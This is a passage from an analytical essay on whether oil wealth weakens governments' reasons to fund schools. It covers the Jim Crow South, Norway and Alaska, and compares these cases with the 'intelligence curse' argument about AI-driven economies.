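Families can therefore choose less schooling even while the government provides more. A study that counts only years of education could not separate these two effects, which call for different remedies. Building another classroom will not keep a 17-year-old in school if a job pays better, but a scholarship might. If machines took people's jobs, teenagers would no longer have a wage to leave school for, but they might also gain much less by staying.

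### From mayors to national rulers

The Colombian evidence shows that taxes can improve services even if the government never recovers the cost of schooling. A mayor who leaves after four years will not collect tax on the future earnings of today's first-graders. Taxes seem to have improved services sooner, by giving residents a reason to check what the mayor was doing.

That mechanism works only if residents can act on what they learn. Colombians can vote and protest, and a national agency can remove a mayor. Saudis have paid value-added tax since 2018 without gaining any such power over their government. Taxing people under a dictatorship may make them angrier about waste without making the ruler spend better.

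Outside supervision is even harder to reproduce. A Colombian mayor answers to a national government that provides most of the town's money and, since 2012, has had a delegate on the board that approves the town's royalty projects. Obiang has no such authority above him. The IMF has some influence, but he could keep its monitoring programme while refusing to publish his officials' asset declarations.

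Mayors are also a poor guide to how generous a ruler who fears being overthrown might be. Qaboos faced an armed movement trying to take over the state, and he built schools across Oman with oil money. A Colombian mayor who wastes royalties may lose the job and be banned from politics, but does not face a revolution.

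## Black schools in the oil counties of the American South

Colombians can at least vote against a wasteful mayor's party, but states in the American South had taken the vote from nearly all their Black residents by the time oil companies began drilling there in the early 20th century. White school boards divided public money between segregated schools. Even so, oil discoveries brought some new money to Black schools, which the boards already funded, though much less than white ones.

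### How Black citizens lost the vote

After the Civil War, Northern troops occupied the South and formerly enslaved men gained the vote. Frieden et al. (2026) describe massive public investment in education during this period, known as Reconstruction. According to Margo's *The Political Economy of Segregated Schools* (1990), the planters who had owned slaves largely paid for it. In the 1870s, white Democrats used fraud and violence to regain control, then cut school budgets, but many Black men continued to vote.

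In the 1890s a new party, the Populists, tried to unite poor white and Black voters. Democrats responded with laws that required voters to pass a literacy test or pay a poll tax. The tax was at most $2, but in some states voters had to pay it months in advance, along with any unpaid tax from earlier years. Margo cites the historian J. Morgan Kousser's estimate that these restrictions cut turnout by 62% among Black voters and 26% among white voters. In Louisiana, a new registration law removed 90% of Black voters from the rolls.

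### What disenfranchisement did to school budgets

Before these laws, many middle-class white parents opposed higher school taxes because Black pupils would share the money. Suppose half of a county's pupils are Black and white residents pay all the taxes. If the board must treat pupils equally, every extra $1 for a white pupil requires another $1 for a Black pupil. Giving all the new money to white pupils would halve what taxpayers pay for the same improvement in white schools. Margo argues that disenfranchisement made better white schools cheaper in this way. Several states then changed their constitutions to allow local school taxes.

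School boards in counties with large Black majorities could improve white schools without a new tax by diverting state money allotted for Black children. States typically gave each county money for every school-age child, Black or white, and let the local board divide it. "Colored children are mighty profitable to us," one superintendent said. Where three-quarters of pupils were Black, spending $1 less on each Black pupil freed another $3 for each white pupil.

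Most of the growth in white school budgets did not come from such transfers, however. In Mississippi, real spending per Black pupil fell by $1.60 between 1890 and 1910, enough to fund an extra $1.96 per white pupil, but spending per white pupil rose by $9.26. Black schools therefore lost far more by being left out of the expansion than from cuts to their existing funding.

Louisiana published voter registration by race, so Margo could test whether Black voters had protected their schools. For every dollar they spent per white pupil, the state's schools spent about 40 cents per Black pupil in 1896 and about half that by 1910. Using data on 57 parishes (Louisiana's counties), Margo estimated that the loss of Black voters explained 23% of the fall in this ratio. The estimate is imprecise, and its key term is significant only at about the 25% level rather than the usual 5%. Margo thought 23%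 was probably too low, partly because Democrats had kept Black voters who had died or left on the rolls to inflate their own vote.

Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, used a stronger design, pairing neighbouring counties across state borders and following them from 1870 to 1920. These counties usually had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but their states restricted voting at different times. The table shows his estimates of the effect of adding one voting restriction, either a poll tax or a literacy test.

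| Outcome | Effect of one more restriction |
|---|---|
| Voter turnout | 8 to 22% lower |
| Teachers per Black child | 10 to 23% lower |
| Teachers per white child | No significant change |
| Farm value per acre | 3.5% higher |
| Black population | 4% lower |

When Naidu instead compared border counties with neighbours in the same state, the effects disappeared, as they should if the laws caused them. But states often passed several laws at about the same time. After he controlled for property requirements and the secret ballot, which made voting harder for people who could not read, the effect on Black schools shrank and narrowly missed significance even at the 10% level.

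Margo's finding that spending on white schools rose is consistent with the unchanged number of teachers per white child, because boards could spend the money on longer terms, new buildings and higher salaries.

Naidu's results for land are relevant to whether governments look after people whose work they need. Landowners relied on Black workers, but their land rose in value even as some of those workers left. Farm output did not clearly increase, so the most likely explanation is lower costs, including lower taxes. Naidu estimated that landowners gained about 12%, while Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income. These estimates depend on his model of wages and migration, but they suggest that employers can need workers and still profit from denying them public services.

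### When a county struck oil

Drillers found large oil fields in Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma in the early 20th century. In *Oil discoveries and education provision in the Postbellum South*, Maurer (2019) used a difference-in-differences comparison of counties with and without large oil fields to study how oil wealth affected schools.

Oil money reached these schools unusually directly. Maurer's *Public education benefited from oil booms in the postbellum South* (2018) explains that counties benefited through local property taxes, a key source of school funding, rather than through royalties from a central government, as in Colombia.

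Maurer's conclusions changed between his 2018 working paper, *Oil discoveries and education spending in the postbellum south*, and the article he published a year later.

| Outcome in oil counties | 2018 working paper | 2019 article |
|---|---|---|
| Local revenue and education spending | Rose | Rose |
| Teachers | Quality of white teachers rose | Nominal wages rose |
| Participation in the Rosenwald programme | More likely | More likely |
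| Pupils per teacher | Fell substantially for Black children | Did not improve |
| Enrolment or attendance | Enrolment did not rise | Attendance did not rise |

The Rosenwald programme was a charitable fund that helped build schools for Black children in the rural South if communities contributed too. In the 2018 version of the paper, oil counties put more public money into the programme, built more of its schools and hired more teachers for them.

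The two versions disagree mainly about class sizes. Maurer described the 2018 figures as "theoretical" student-teacher ratios, so they may not have measured actual class sizes. The 2019 article emphasises that oil also increased the population. A county with 1,000 pupils and 25 teachers, for example, has 40 pupils per teacher. If a boom brings 400 more pupils and the board hires 10 more teachers, the county has 40% more teachers but the same ratio. The published article is the better guide, and it concludes that oil money expanded schooling without improving every aspect of it.

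The rise in teachers' nominal wages, which are not adjusted for prices, also does not show that teaching improved, because a boom can raise prices and the wages other employers pay.

Kilgore, in East Texas, grew from 500 people to 12,000 within a few years of an oil discovery in 1930, according to The East Texas Weekend's *Black Gold That Saved East Texas* (2024). The town soon outgrew its 1913 school and replaced it in 1933, according to The Historical Marker Database. The database's *Kilgore Colored and C. B. Dansby Schools* adds that the district put up a new brick building for Black pupils in 1935. With so many new residents, both buildings may have provided little more than the space needed for the growing number of children.

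Joining the Rosenwald programme also did not guarantee that Black schools kept all the money. Baker, an economist who studied Georgia's school boards, cites a 2013 study of five Southern states by Carruthers and Wanamaker. Local matching should have raised spending on Black schools by about $2 for each dollar the fund donated, but the study found that it rose by only 87 cents, while spending on white schools rose by $1.34. Boards apparently used the donations to replace money they would otherwise have spent on Black pupils. If oil counties did the same, counting their Rosenwald schools would overstate what Black children gained from oil.

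Oil had a clearer effect on schooling when the money went directly to Black families, who then did not have to persuade a white school board to share it. Villarreal (2025) studied Creek Freedmen in Oklahoma, Black landholders whose families had once been enslaved by members of the Creek Nation. Drillers struck oil on some families' land and not on others', largely by chance. Young people in families with oil were less likely to work, stayed in school longer and reached higher levels of education.

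### Why boards spent anything on Black pupils

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal wondered in 1944 why white officials had not stopped funding Black schools altogether once Black citizens could no longer vote. Some officials were proud of how little they spent. In 1907 the superintendent of Newton County, Georgia, boasted that only three other counties in the state paid Black teachers so little. The county's grand jury, which chose the school board, praised his efficiency.

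Baker (2019), in *Finding the fat*, tested the possible explanations using a quirk in Georgia's school funding. The state divided its school fund among counties by their number of school-age children, but counted the children only every five years. A county whose population had grown slowly could therefore lose a large part of its state money in a single year. After the 1913 count, one county's allocation fell by 20.8% and another's rose by 36.3%.

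If boards funded Black schools out of goodwill, or because white residents benefited from living among educated people, their spending on those schools should have risen and fallen with their revenue. If they wanted only to satisfy the courts or keep their workers, they would have spent the minimum needed, whatever their revenue.

The results fit the second prediction. When a county lost $1 of state money per pupil, spending on teaching fell by $1.21 per white pupil and hardly changed per Black pupil. The drop per white pupil could exceed $1 because the $1 was an average over all pupils, while almost all of the cut fell on white schools. Black schools escaped the cuts because boards already spent so little on them, only about a quarter as much on teaching each Black pupil as on each white pupil.

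An earlier draft, Baker's *Finding the Fat* (2016), reports that nearly every county received more money from the state after the 1918 count, and that all of the increase went to white schools. The Rosenwald programme may explain why Black schools in the oil counties did gain, because a school board could not collect the donation without building a school for Black children.

Baker's test cannot show whether boards feared lawsuits or the loss of workers, since both would produce a fixed minimum. The law required segregated schools to be equal, and even Southern courts would probably have objected if a state had closed all its Black elementary schools. But the courts demanded little more. In *Cumming v. Richmond County* (1899), the US Supreme Court let a Georgia board close its only Black public high school, supposedly to save money for younger Black pupils. Margo points out that the number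 of Black high schools grew steadily after the First World War, while that ruling still stood. Competition for workers might explain this growth, which is hard to attribute to fear of lawsuits.

### The threat of leaving

Black parents could not vote for a better school board, but they could move to a district that had one. Margo (1991) argued in *Segregated Schools and the Mobility Hypothesis* that their ability to move limited how badly local governments could treat them. The South had thousands of small school districts, so families often did not have to move far, and it would have been hard for all the boards to agree to keep Black schools equally poor.

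In one district of Wilson County, North Carolina, the board failed to buy a site for a Black school. At least a third of the best Black tenants and labourers moved to other districts that had schools. Before the year ended, several farmers had offered the board free land. The state's school superintendent told this story in 1910 to warn white officials against cutting Black schools further.

The threat of Black residents leaving became more serious during the Great Migration, when large numbers of Black Southerners moved north. In 1926 the school board in East Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, discussed the steady loss of Black residents and concluded that it had to offer better schools and longer terms to keep them. The board also had a financial reason to keep them, because Black children brought in $20,000 more in state aid than the parish spent on their education. Across the South, school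 years for Black children began to lengthen in the 1920s, and more Black high schools opened. Baker's draft found that after Georgia's 1923 count, spending on Black pupils did fall when state money fell, by 45 cents for each dollar lost. This may be because boards were by then spending more than the bare minimum.

But not all employers wanted better schools. Some thought education would make Black workers more useful, but no employer could be sure of benefiting, because an educated worker might leave. Keeping schools poor could help hold people on the farms. Employers who supported schooling often wanted it only to prepare Black people for the jobs they already did. Mohammed and Mohnen's *Black Economic Progress in the Jim Crow South* finds that Rosenwald schools brought more Black women into paid work and improved their occupations, but finds little evidence that men's occupations improved.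 The gains were concentrated in jobs that Black workers already commonly held.

### Without votes but still needed as workers

Southern states took political power from Black citizens while employers continued to depend on their labour, so the case comes close to isolating the effect of losing the vote. Black schools survived, but from 1910 to 1940 they received a small and roughly constant fraction of what white schools received. Segregation and racial violence also worsened around the same time, which makes the effect harder to isolate, though Naidu's border comparison reduces that problem. Oil brought new tax revenue, but local farms still needed workers, so the basic situation did not change.

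Migration, philanthropy and the courts all helped Black schools, but none of them was a substitute for the vote. Spending on Black and white schools became much more equal only in the 1940s, after the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had begun to win lawsuits over teachers' pay and university places. By then Southern officials hoped that improving Black schools would help preserve segregation.

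The threat that Black Southerners would leave put the least pressure on states in higher education. Too few left to study law to hurt the region's economy, and states found it cheaper to pay for them to study elsewhere than to open law schools for them. Universities were among the NAACP's first targets in court.

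## Norway and Alaska, where voters control the oil money

Norway and Alaska already had elected governments when companies found large oil fields there in the late 1960s, so elected politicians decided what to do with the money. Norway saved most of it and kept taxing its people. Alaska abolished its income tax and began sending every resident a yearly payment. Both still provide schools for all children, but in Alaska school funding competes with the payment for state money.

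### Norway before oil

Norway's constitution has protected the press since 1814, and university-trained officials ran much of the government for the rest of the nineteenth century. Cabinets have needed the support of parliament since 1884. Nearly all men gained the vote in 1898, and women gained it on the same terms in 1913.

Norway had mass schooling before it had mass voting. A 1739 decree required rural parishes to teach children to read, mainly so that the Lutheran church could confirm them, a motive much like Frederick II's in Prussia. In 1969, the year Phillips Petroleum found the Ekofisk field, parliament made nine years of school compulsory nationwide. The state also began subsidising newspapers that year, especially small ones and those with a larger local rival. Both decisions came before the state had any oil revenue.

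### The fund and the spending rule

Oil companies in Norway pay a 78% tax on their profits from production. The state also owns stakes in many fields and two-thirds of the largest producer, Equinor. It puts all its net income from petroleum into a national fund, which parliament created in 1990. The fund invests only abroad, which limits Dutch disease. At the end of 2025 it held more than 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion), or over 3.5 million kroner per resident.

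Each year the government draws up a budget without oil income and covers the deficit with money from the fund. Under a rule adopted in 2001, these withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government estimated at 4% until 2017 and at 3% since. A fund of 20 trillion kroner can support about 600 billion kroner of spending a year. If high gas prices bring in an extra 500 billion, it all goes into the fund, and annual spending can rise by only about 15 billion. The rule is a guideline that a majority in parliament could drop, so it lasts only as long as voters and parties support it.

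Petroleum has provided roughly a third of Norway's state revenue in recent years, but because the state saves much of that money, taxes still pay for most public services. Value-added tax is 25%, and a worker on average pay loses about a third of any extra wages to income tax and social contributions. At that rate, the treasury in the earlier schooling example would recover about 1,281 from extra earnings for every 1,000 it spent. So Norway still has a financial reason to educate people, which most oil states have lost.

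Norway has spent more than 6% of GDP on public education in most years this century, compared with a world average of almost 5% in 1997. Norway's share dips when high gas prices push up GDP. The country also ranks first in the world for press freedom.

### Hydropower money in Norwegian towns

The spending rule keeps oil money away from politicians who might waste it, so the national budget cannot show how carefully they would use a windfall. Some Norwegian municipalities do receive windfalls from the power plants on their rivers. *Local natural resource curse?* (Borge, Parmer and Torvik, 2015) examines how those municipalities used the money between 2001 and 2007.

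Elected municipal councils in Norway run schools up to tenth grade, child care, care for the elderly and basic health services. About half of the municipalities also earn money from hydropower, through taxes on the plants and a right to buy some of the electricity cheaply. In the richest municipalities, hydropower provides about half or more of all revenue.

Borge and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing an index of the quantity and quality of services by what each municipality spent on them, adjusted for local costs. Badly run councils might seek extra money to make up for their waste, which would make the money look like the cause of the inefficiency. To avoid this problem, the researchers predicted each municipality's hydropower income from its rivers' steepness and flow, its rainfall and the electricity price.

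An extra 1,000 kroner per resident (about $165) lowered efficiency by 2.6 points, on a scale where the average is 100. The average municipality had revenue of about 30,400 kroner per resident in 2007, so this was an increase of about 3%. If spending on services rose by the same proportion, services improved by only about 0.6%. Residents of rich municipalities got little for the extra money, though their schools were no worse. Some of the spending may have brought benefits too late for a seven-year study to detect.

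However, when Borge and colleagues compared each municipality with itself over time, hydropower money did no more harm than other revenue. An extra 1,000 kroner from hydropower lowered efficiency by 3.0 points, and the same amount from other sources lowered it by 3.9. They called this test only indicative, because a council's own decisions can affect both kinds of revenue. Hydropower money looked much worse than other revenue in a simple comparison of different municipalities.

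Martínez found the opposite in Colombia, where tax money improved services far more than royalties did. Norway may differ because its national government sets the rates of most local taxes. A council can receive more tax revenue without asking residents to pay a higher rate, so they have no special reason to check how it spends the money. National law also regulates the main services, which limits how badly a council can neglect them.

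### Alaska without an income tax

Alaska is a harder test of whether votes alone can protect schools. Voters created its oil fund, the Permanent Fund, in 1976. The legislature abolished the personal income tax in 1980, and the state paid its first dividend from the fund in 1982. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped residents with a personal stake in the fund would stop politicians from raiding it.

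The state has no general sales tax either. It relies mainly on petroleum revenue and the fund's investment earnings, neither of which depends on how well the rest of Alaska's economy does. *Alaska's fiscal options* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of Alaska Anchorage, calls this the "Alaska disconnect". If a new employer hires a thousand graduates from other states, Alaska pays for their children's schooling but collects almost nothing from their wages.

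Alaska used to set its dividend by formula. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that lawmakers could ignore the formula because it is not in the state constitution, according to States Newsroom's *Alaska House passes draft operating budget*. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2018 lawmakers began using the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. They now decide each year how to divide those earnings between dividends and services.

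Alaska has spent a large part of its oil money on public services. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, when the old formula would have paid about $3,800. With around 625,000 recipients, the difference comes to about $1.75 billion a year. Politicians have cut the dividend heavily to keep the government running, although they could have preserved more of it by bringing back the income tax.

Larger dividends are still popular. In 2022, when oil prices were high, each resident received $3,284, including a one-time energy payment. Governor Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won re-election that November. Bill Walker, one of his defeated opponents, thought the payment had helped Dunleavy. "It's hard to argue with money being sent out," Walker said in PBS's *Mike Dunleavy becomes 1st Alaska governor reelected since 1998*.

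### The fight over school funding

Alaska's school funding starts from a base amount per pupil, which a formula adjusts for costs such as special needs. By 2025 the base amount had hardly changed in almost a decade, though schools had received some one-time money. That spring lawmakers voted to raise the base amount by $700, to $6,660, at a cost of about $180 million a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Alaska lawmakers override governor's veto of education funding bill* (2025).

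Dunleavy vetoed the bill, writing that there was "no evidence" that a permanent increase would improve results, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *Education funding boost stands as lawmakers successfully override Dunleavy veto*. Lawmakers overrode the veto in May, after failing to override his vetoes of education bills in March 2024 and April 2025. He then used his line-item veto to cut the increase from $700 to $500.

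His own budget proposal for that year had included $2.58 billion for dividends, up from $996 million the year before, according to *Alaska budget*, a summary by the National Association of State Budget Officers. The extra dividend money would have been almost nine times the full school increase.

Overriding a budget veto takes 45 of Alaska's 60 legislators, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Dunleavy called a special session for August 2025, when some members seemed likely to be away, and at first asked his allies in the House not to attend. *Alaska lawmakers override governor's veto of public school funding* (Brooks and Smith, 2025) reports that one senator took leave from military service in Europe and another flew in from Vietnam. The override passed with exactly 45 votes and was the first of a sitting governor's budget veto since 1987.

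The table shows how these decisions affected the base amount per pupil. The vetoed $200 per pupil would have cost about $51 million, and the last row uses that ratio to convert a later one-time payment into an amount per pupil.

| Stage | Amount per pupil |
|---|---|
| 2024/25, including one-time money | $6,640 |
| 2025/26, as passed in May 2025 | $6,660 |
| 2025/26, after Dunleavy's budget veto | $6,460 |
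| 2025/26, after the August override | $6,660 |
| 2026/27, including one-time oil money | About $7,110 |

The two overrides left schools with only $20 more per pupil than the year before, because the permanent increase replaced one-time money. Dunleavy's version would have been a cut (Alaska Public Media, *Alaska lawmakers override Dunleavy's education funding veto*, 2025).

Dunleavy was open to more spending on schools, but he wanted lawmakers to pair it with changes such as more charter schools and a right to enrol outside one's home district. One senator noted that Dunleavy's bills contained more money than he had vetoed. Alaska's pupils ranked behind those of every other state and Washington, D.C., on a national test, so it was reasonable to ask what the money was achieving.

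In April 2026 the Alaska House passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend and an extra $148 million for schools (KMXT, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). The final deal kept the dividend at $1,000. The war with Iran had raised oil prices, and lawmakers agreed to divide the extra revenue in a fixed order. The first $128 million or so went on a $200 energy payment to each resident, followed by $115 million for schools (Smith, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, 2026). If oil prices had risen less, schools could have received nothing while residents still got their $200.

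The state confirmed the school money only at the end of August, after districts had set their budgets. Fairbanks had planned on about half of the $10.2 million it was due to receive. A record 12 elementary and middle schools closed in Alaska that year, partly because districts were losing pupils to homeschooling and other states.

A legislative task force concluded in November that schools had suffered from "systemic underfunding" and that pupils' achievement had steadily declined. *Alaska Joint Legislative Task Force on Education Funding Recommendations* (2026) called for raising the base amount with inflation. Education groups asked for about $255 million a year, or almost $1,000 more per pupil, to make up for inflation since 2017.

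Dunleavy could not run for a third term in a row, and voters chose a Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, to replace him. Democrats also made gains across the country that month, and Bickerton (2026), in *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*, attributes those gains to the cost of living and the war. The governor's race is therefore weak evidence of what Alaskans want for their schools.

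### Why residents might choose cash

In a state with an income tax, people without children gain something when their neighbours' children go to school, because those children may later pay taxes. Alaska has no income tax, and a well-educated young person who stays there adds almost nothing to the treasury while claiming a dividend every year. So a resident who thinks only of money has little reason to pay for other people's children to go to school.

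Cash is also more certain than school spending. The dividend arrives every autumn, and each person decides how to spend it. School money passes through a district office before it reaches a classroom, and any benefit to pupils may take years to appear. Hammond's plan gave residents a reason to watch the oil money, but it encouraged them to watch the size of the dividend more than the quality of public services.

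The way Alaska pays for schools also affects how much each family contributes. In *The Friday column*, which argues against further dividend cuts, Keithley (2026) considers a school funding increase of $342.6 million a year. Paying for it by cutting dividends would cost each recipient about $550, or $2,200 for a family of four. A flat income tax of about 1% would raise the same amount, partly from people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere. A family of four would pay less under the tax unless its income was above $220,000. Keithley also cites research by the economist Matthew Berman, who found that in some years about 10% of Alaska's children were poor with the dividend and about 15% would have been poor without it.

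A poor family can value its school and still object to losing the dividend to pay for it. Richer residents have the opposite interest, since an income tax would cost them more than a dividend cut would. The Alaska Current (2026) argues that wealthy Alaskans gained far more from the end of the income tax than anyone has gained from dividends. If poor voters defend the dividend while rich ones block the tax, schools can lose money even though most people want them to have more.

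Many Alaskans want more public investment. Smith (2026), in *Alaska legislative task force hears overwhelming public support for more investment*, describes residents asking for money to deal with teacher shortages, special education and energy costs. Business groups have joined them, including the Anchorage Chamber of Commerce, which urged lawmakers to override the 2025 budget veto because families were leaving the state. Southern school boards faced similar pressure when Black workers began moving away, although Alaskans, unlike most of those workers, can also vote.

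Norway avoids this contest because its fund pays no dividend. Norwegians receive the oil money mainly as public services and lower taxes than they would otherwise pay, so they do not see a yearly payment shrink when the school budget grows.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

Voters can protect schools only if they keep the right to vote, and political scientists disagree about whether oil threatens that right. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, Michael Ross found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He argued that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

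Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such comparisons mix the effects of oil with other lasting differences between countries. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the 19th century, and found no sign that growing resource income made a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that oil harmed democracy only after governments took control of the industry. Until the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If they are right, oil could have had little effect on average since 1800 and still be harmful today.

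Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, asked whether the effect depends on how democratic a country already is. They built synthetic controls for 12 developing countries to study the effect of passing the peak of oil discoveries, after which new finds become rarer. They reasoned that a ruler who expects fewer finds will try harder to keep others away from the remaining oil, unless democratic institutions stop him.

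On average, the countries' democracy scores ended up 8% lower than those of their synthetic controls. India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic before the peak, showed no significant change. The table gives scores for six of the countries about 20 years after the peak, on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Country | Actual score | Synthetic control |
|---|---|---|
| India | 8.0 | 9.7 |
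| Colombia | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Brazil | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Cameroon | −4.0 | 4.6 |
| Viet Nam | −7.0 | 5.1 |
| Gabon | −4.0 | −7.9 |

India and Colombia both scored about two points below their synthetic controls, but the method often produced gaps of that size in countries where nothing had happened. This does not prove that oil did no harm. Colombia also looked worse on a second measure of democracy, although its synthetic control fitted poorly on that measure. Two undemocratic countries, Mexico and Tunisia, showed no lasting significant effect either, so prior democracy does not fully explain why some countries showed no such effect.

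Viet Nam's large gap probably has little to do with oil. Its oil discoveries peaked in 1975, the year the communist North won the war and took over the South. Bulgaria, where communist rule ended around 1990, makes up more than a third of Viet Nam's synthetic control. The gap may therefore mostly reflect the survival of Viet Nam's Communist Party.

Masi and Ricciuti cite a 2011 study by Kevin Tsui that fits this pattern. It found that larger oil discoveries slowed the move to democracy in undemocratic countries but had no such effect in democracies. Masi and Ricciuti's own sample did not include Norway or any other rich country. *Oil discoveries and democracy* (2016), their earlier draft, explains that they excluded developed countries whose democracy scores never changed.

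### How much institutions can explain

The institutions Norway had before it found oil probably explain much of its success. Its politicians faced competitive elections and a critical press, and they had capable officials to collect the money and manage the fund. But Norway also kept its taxes, and most Norwegians work outside the oil industry in jobs that require education. Votes, taxes and the need for educated workers each gave the government a reason to keep funding schools, so Norway's record cannot show whether votes alone would have been enough.

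Alaska taxes its residents so little that it has lost most of the fiscal reason to educate them, but its democracy has outside protection. The US Constitution and federal courts would stop a governor who tried to cancel elections or close newspapers, however much oil money he controlled. The state constitution requires a system of public schools open to all children, and families who dislike the schools can move to another state without a visa. Employers also still need workers. These protections have kept schools open, but school funding has not kept up with inflation.

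Voters with similar institutions can also make different choices. Norway and Alaska both had free elections, which explains why neither government could simply keep the oil money. But elections do not explain why Norway used its fund to support public services while Alaska promised its residents cash.

Two successes would also be unsurprising even if good institutions often failed. If they protected only half of all democracies that found oil, two of those democracies chosen at random would both succeed a quarter of the time. And researchers often cite Norway because it succeeded, so it is not a random example.

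Venezuela is a less encouraging case. It became a democracy in 1958 and held competitive elections throughout the oil boom of the 1970s, but Hugo Chávez, who first won office in an election, later weakened the courts and the press. Venezuela had become a major oil exporter decades before it became a democracy, so its institutions, unlike Norway's, developed around oil money. This supports the view that it matters whether democracy or oil comes first, but it also means Norway offers little guidance to countries that already depend on oil.

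## Does the comparison between oil and AI hold?

Oil has never made a whole population's work unnecessary. Norway and Alaska sell a lot of oil and still need people to teach, build and nurse. Drago and Laine argue that AI could leave governments with plenty of revenue and little use for their people's work. The comparison with oil works best for taxes and less well for who receives the money, because oil income often goes straight to a government while AI profits go to companies. AI might also remove some reasons to invest in people that oil leaves in place, such as the fear of revolt.

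### The intelligence curse, step by step

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago, built on an essay by Laine. Laine argued that AI able to replace workers would make machines and other capital more important relative to people, and so give society less reason to care about people. The fuller version that Drago and Laine published in 2025 has four steps.

1. AI does nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can, which makes most people economically redundant.
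2. Income moves from wages to the profits of companies that own AI systems, chips, energy and land.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from those companies instead of taxes on workers.
4. Schools, free speech and reliable courts no longer pay for themselves by making people productive, so governments lose a reason to provide them.

Researchers disagree about the first step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes expectations that range from net job creation to nearly full unemployment. Optimists think AI will take over parts of most jobs and that workers will learn to do the rest with its help. The third step is far from complete. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022.

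Drago and Laine add that a state taxing its AI companies to support its citizens may fall behind one that lets its companies reinvest everything. Oil states face less of this competitive pressure, since an oil field cannot move abroad when the tax rate rises.

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument, which they called gradual disempowerment. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human work. As machines take over the work, people lose the influence it gave them. Their votes and purchases may also count for less, because those who profit from AI can spend more on shaping laws and opinion. The argument does not depend on a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a seizure of power.

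The AI researcher Andrew Ng made an earlier version of this comparison in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. He described a ruler who hires foreign contractors to extract oil, pays security forces with the proceeds and has little reason to educate anyone else. Ng proposed making AI tools cheap and training as many people as possible to understand them. That would help as long as a person with an AI tool produces more than the tool alone, but would do much less for people whose work adds nothing to what the tool produces.

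### Checking the claims about oil states

Several of Drago and Laine's examples fit their argument badly. They list Norway among the states that get most of their money from resources, although they put oil's share of its state revenue at about 30%. They put the share at 75% for Saudi Arabia, but its finance ministry expected about 54% in 2025.

Drago and Laine also point to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals and widespread extreme poverty. But unmined minerals bring in no revenue, and mining provides only about a third of the state's revenue. The World Bank, which they quote, blames conflict and authoritarian rule for the country's humanitarian crisis. The government collects too little to run the country, so it is a poor example of a state whose wealth frees it from needing its people.

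Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti for the claim that most states became less democratic after discovering oil. The study measured what happened after oil discoveries had peaked, and its evidence that democracies avoid the harm comes from only two countries.

The claim that rentier states invest only what they need to extract oil is also too strong, because schooling rose faster in Smith's new resource producers in the developing world than in neighbouring countries.

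Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make a more serious error in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty", which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. According to Eibl and Hertog, deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, and nearly 95% of Omani adults could read by 2015. Saudi Arabia's income per person is close to that of Czechia and Portugal, and most working citizens in the Gulf have held public jobs. Both countries do have poor citizens, and many of their foreign workers are poorer still.

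The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela. The last official figure, for 2015, put about a third of households in poverty, and a 2021 survey by Andrés Bello Catholic University in Caracas put about three-quarters of people in extreme poverty. However, the worst of this came after the country's oil income collapsed, so it does not show how a government behaves when it has plenty of money and does not need its people.

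### Oil and AI compared

The table compares an oil state with one in which AI could do most work.

| Reason to invest in people | With oil | With AI that can do most work |
|---|---|---|
| Future taxes | Weak, though schooling still raises wages outside the oil industry | Weaker, since schooling may not raise wages anywhere |
| Votes | Remain where elections are real | Remain where elections are real |
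| Fear of revolt | Remains, and oil helps pay for both schools and soldiers | Could fade if machines do the watching and fighting |
| Soldiers | Weaker, since money can buy weapons and foreign troops | Could disappear if weapons need few operators |
| Loyalty taught in school | Remains | Remains while opinion matters, and the lessons get cheaper |
| Information about officials | Weaker, since a badly run district costs the treasury less | Could disappear if AI audits officials or replaces them |

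AI could also remove a reason to invest in schools that the table does not list. In the American South, school boards sometimes improved Black schools to keep Black workers from leaving, even though the parents could not vote. They would have no such reason if machines did the farm work.

Drago and Laine stress that AI does not run out. Oman and Saudi Arabia began preparing citizens for private-sector jobs partly because oil cannot support them forever, and a government funded by AI profits would not face that limit. But AI needs constant reinvestment. An oil field left alone for ten years keeps its oil, whereas chips wear out and a rival can release a better system within months. AI revenue may therefore be less secure than oil revenue for any one country, even if the technology lasts. That insecurity would help ordinary people only if their work could replace the lost income.

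AI will also arrive in countries that already have schools, and many of these countries are democracies. Norway's history suggests that institutions built before a windfall can survive it. Schools alone offer less protection, since Niyazov inherited a complete school system in Turkmenistan and cut it. Several leading AI companies are Chinese, so AI is not only a matter for democracies.

### Who receives the money

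An AI economy could easily meet two of Beblawi's four conditions for a rentier state: rent might dominate the economy, and few people would be involved in producing it. His condition that rent must come from abroad matters less if machines can produce it at home without much human work. But AI profits fail the fourth condition, that the government be the main recipient, because they go first to company owners and the state gets only what it can tax.

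If a government must bargain with powerful AI companies, the outcome could be better or worse than in an oil state. The government cannot buy loyalty as freely as Kuwait's rulers did. But the companies may gain enough influence to keep their taxes low, leaving less money for schools whatever the government wants.

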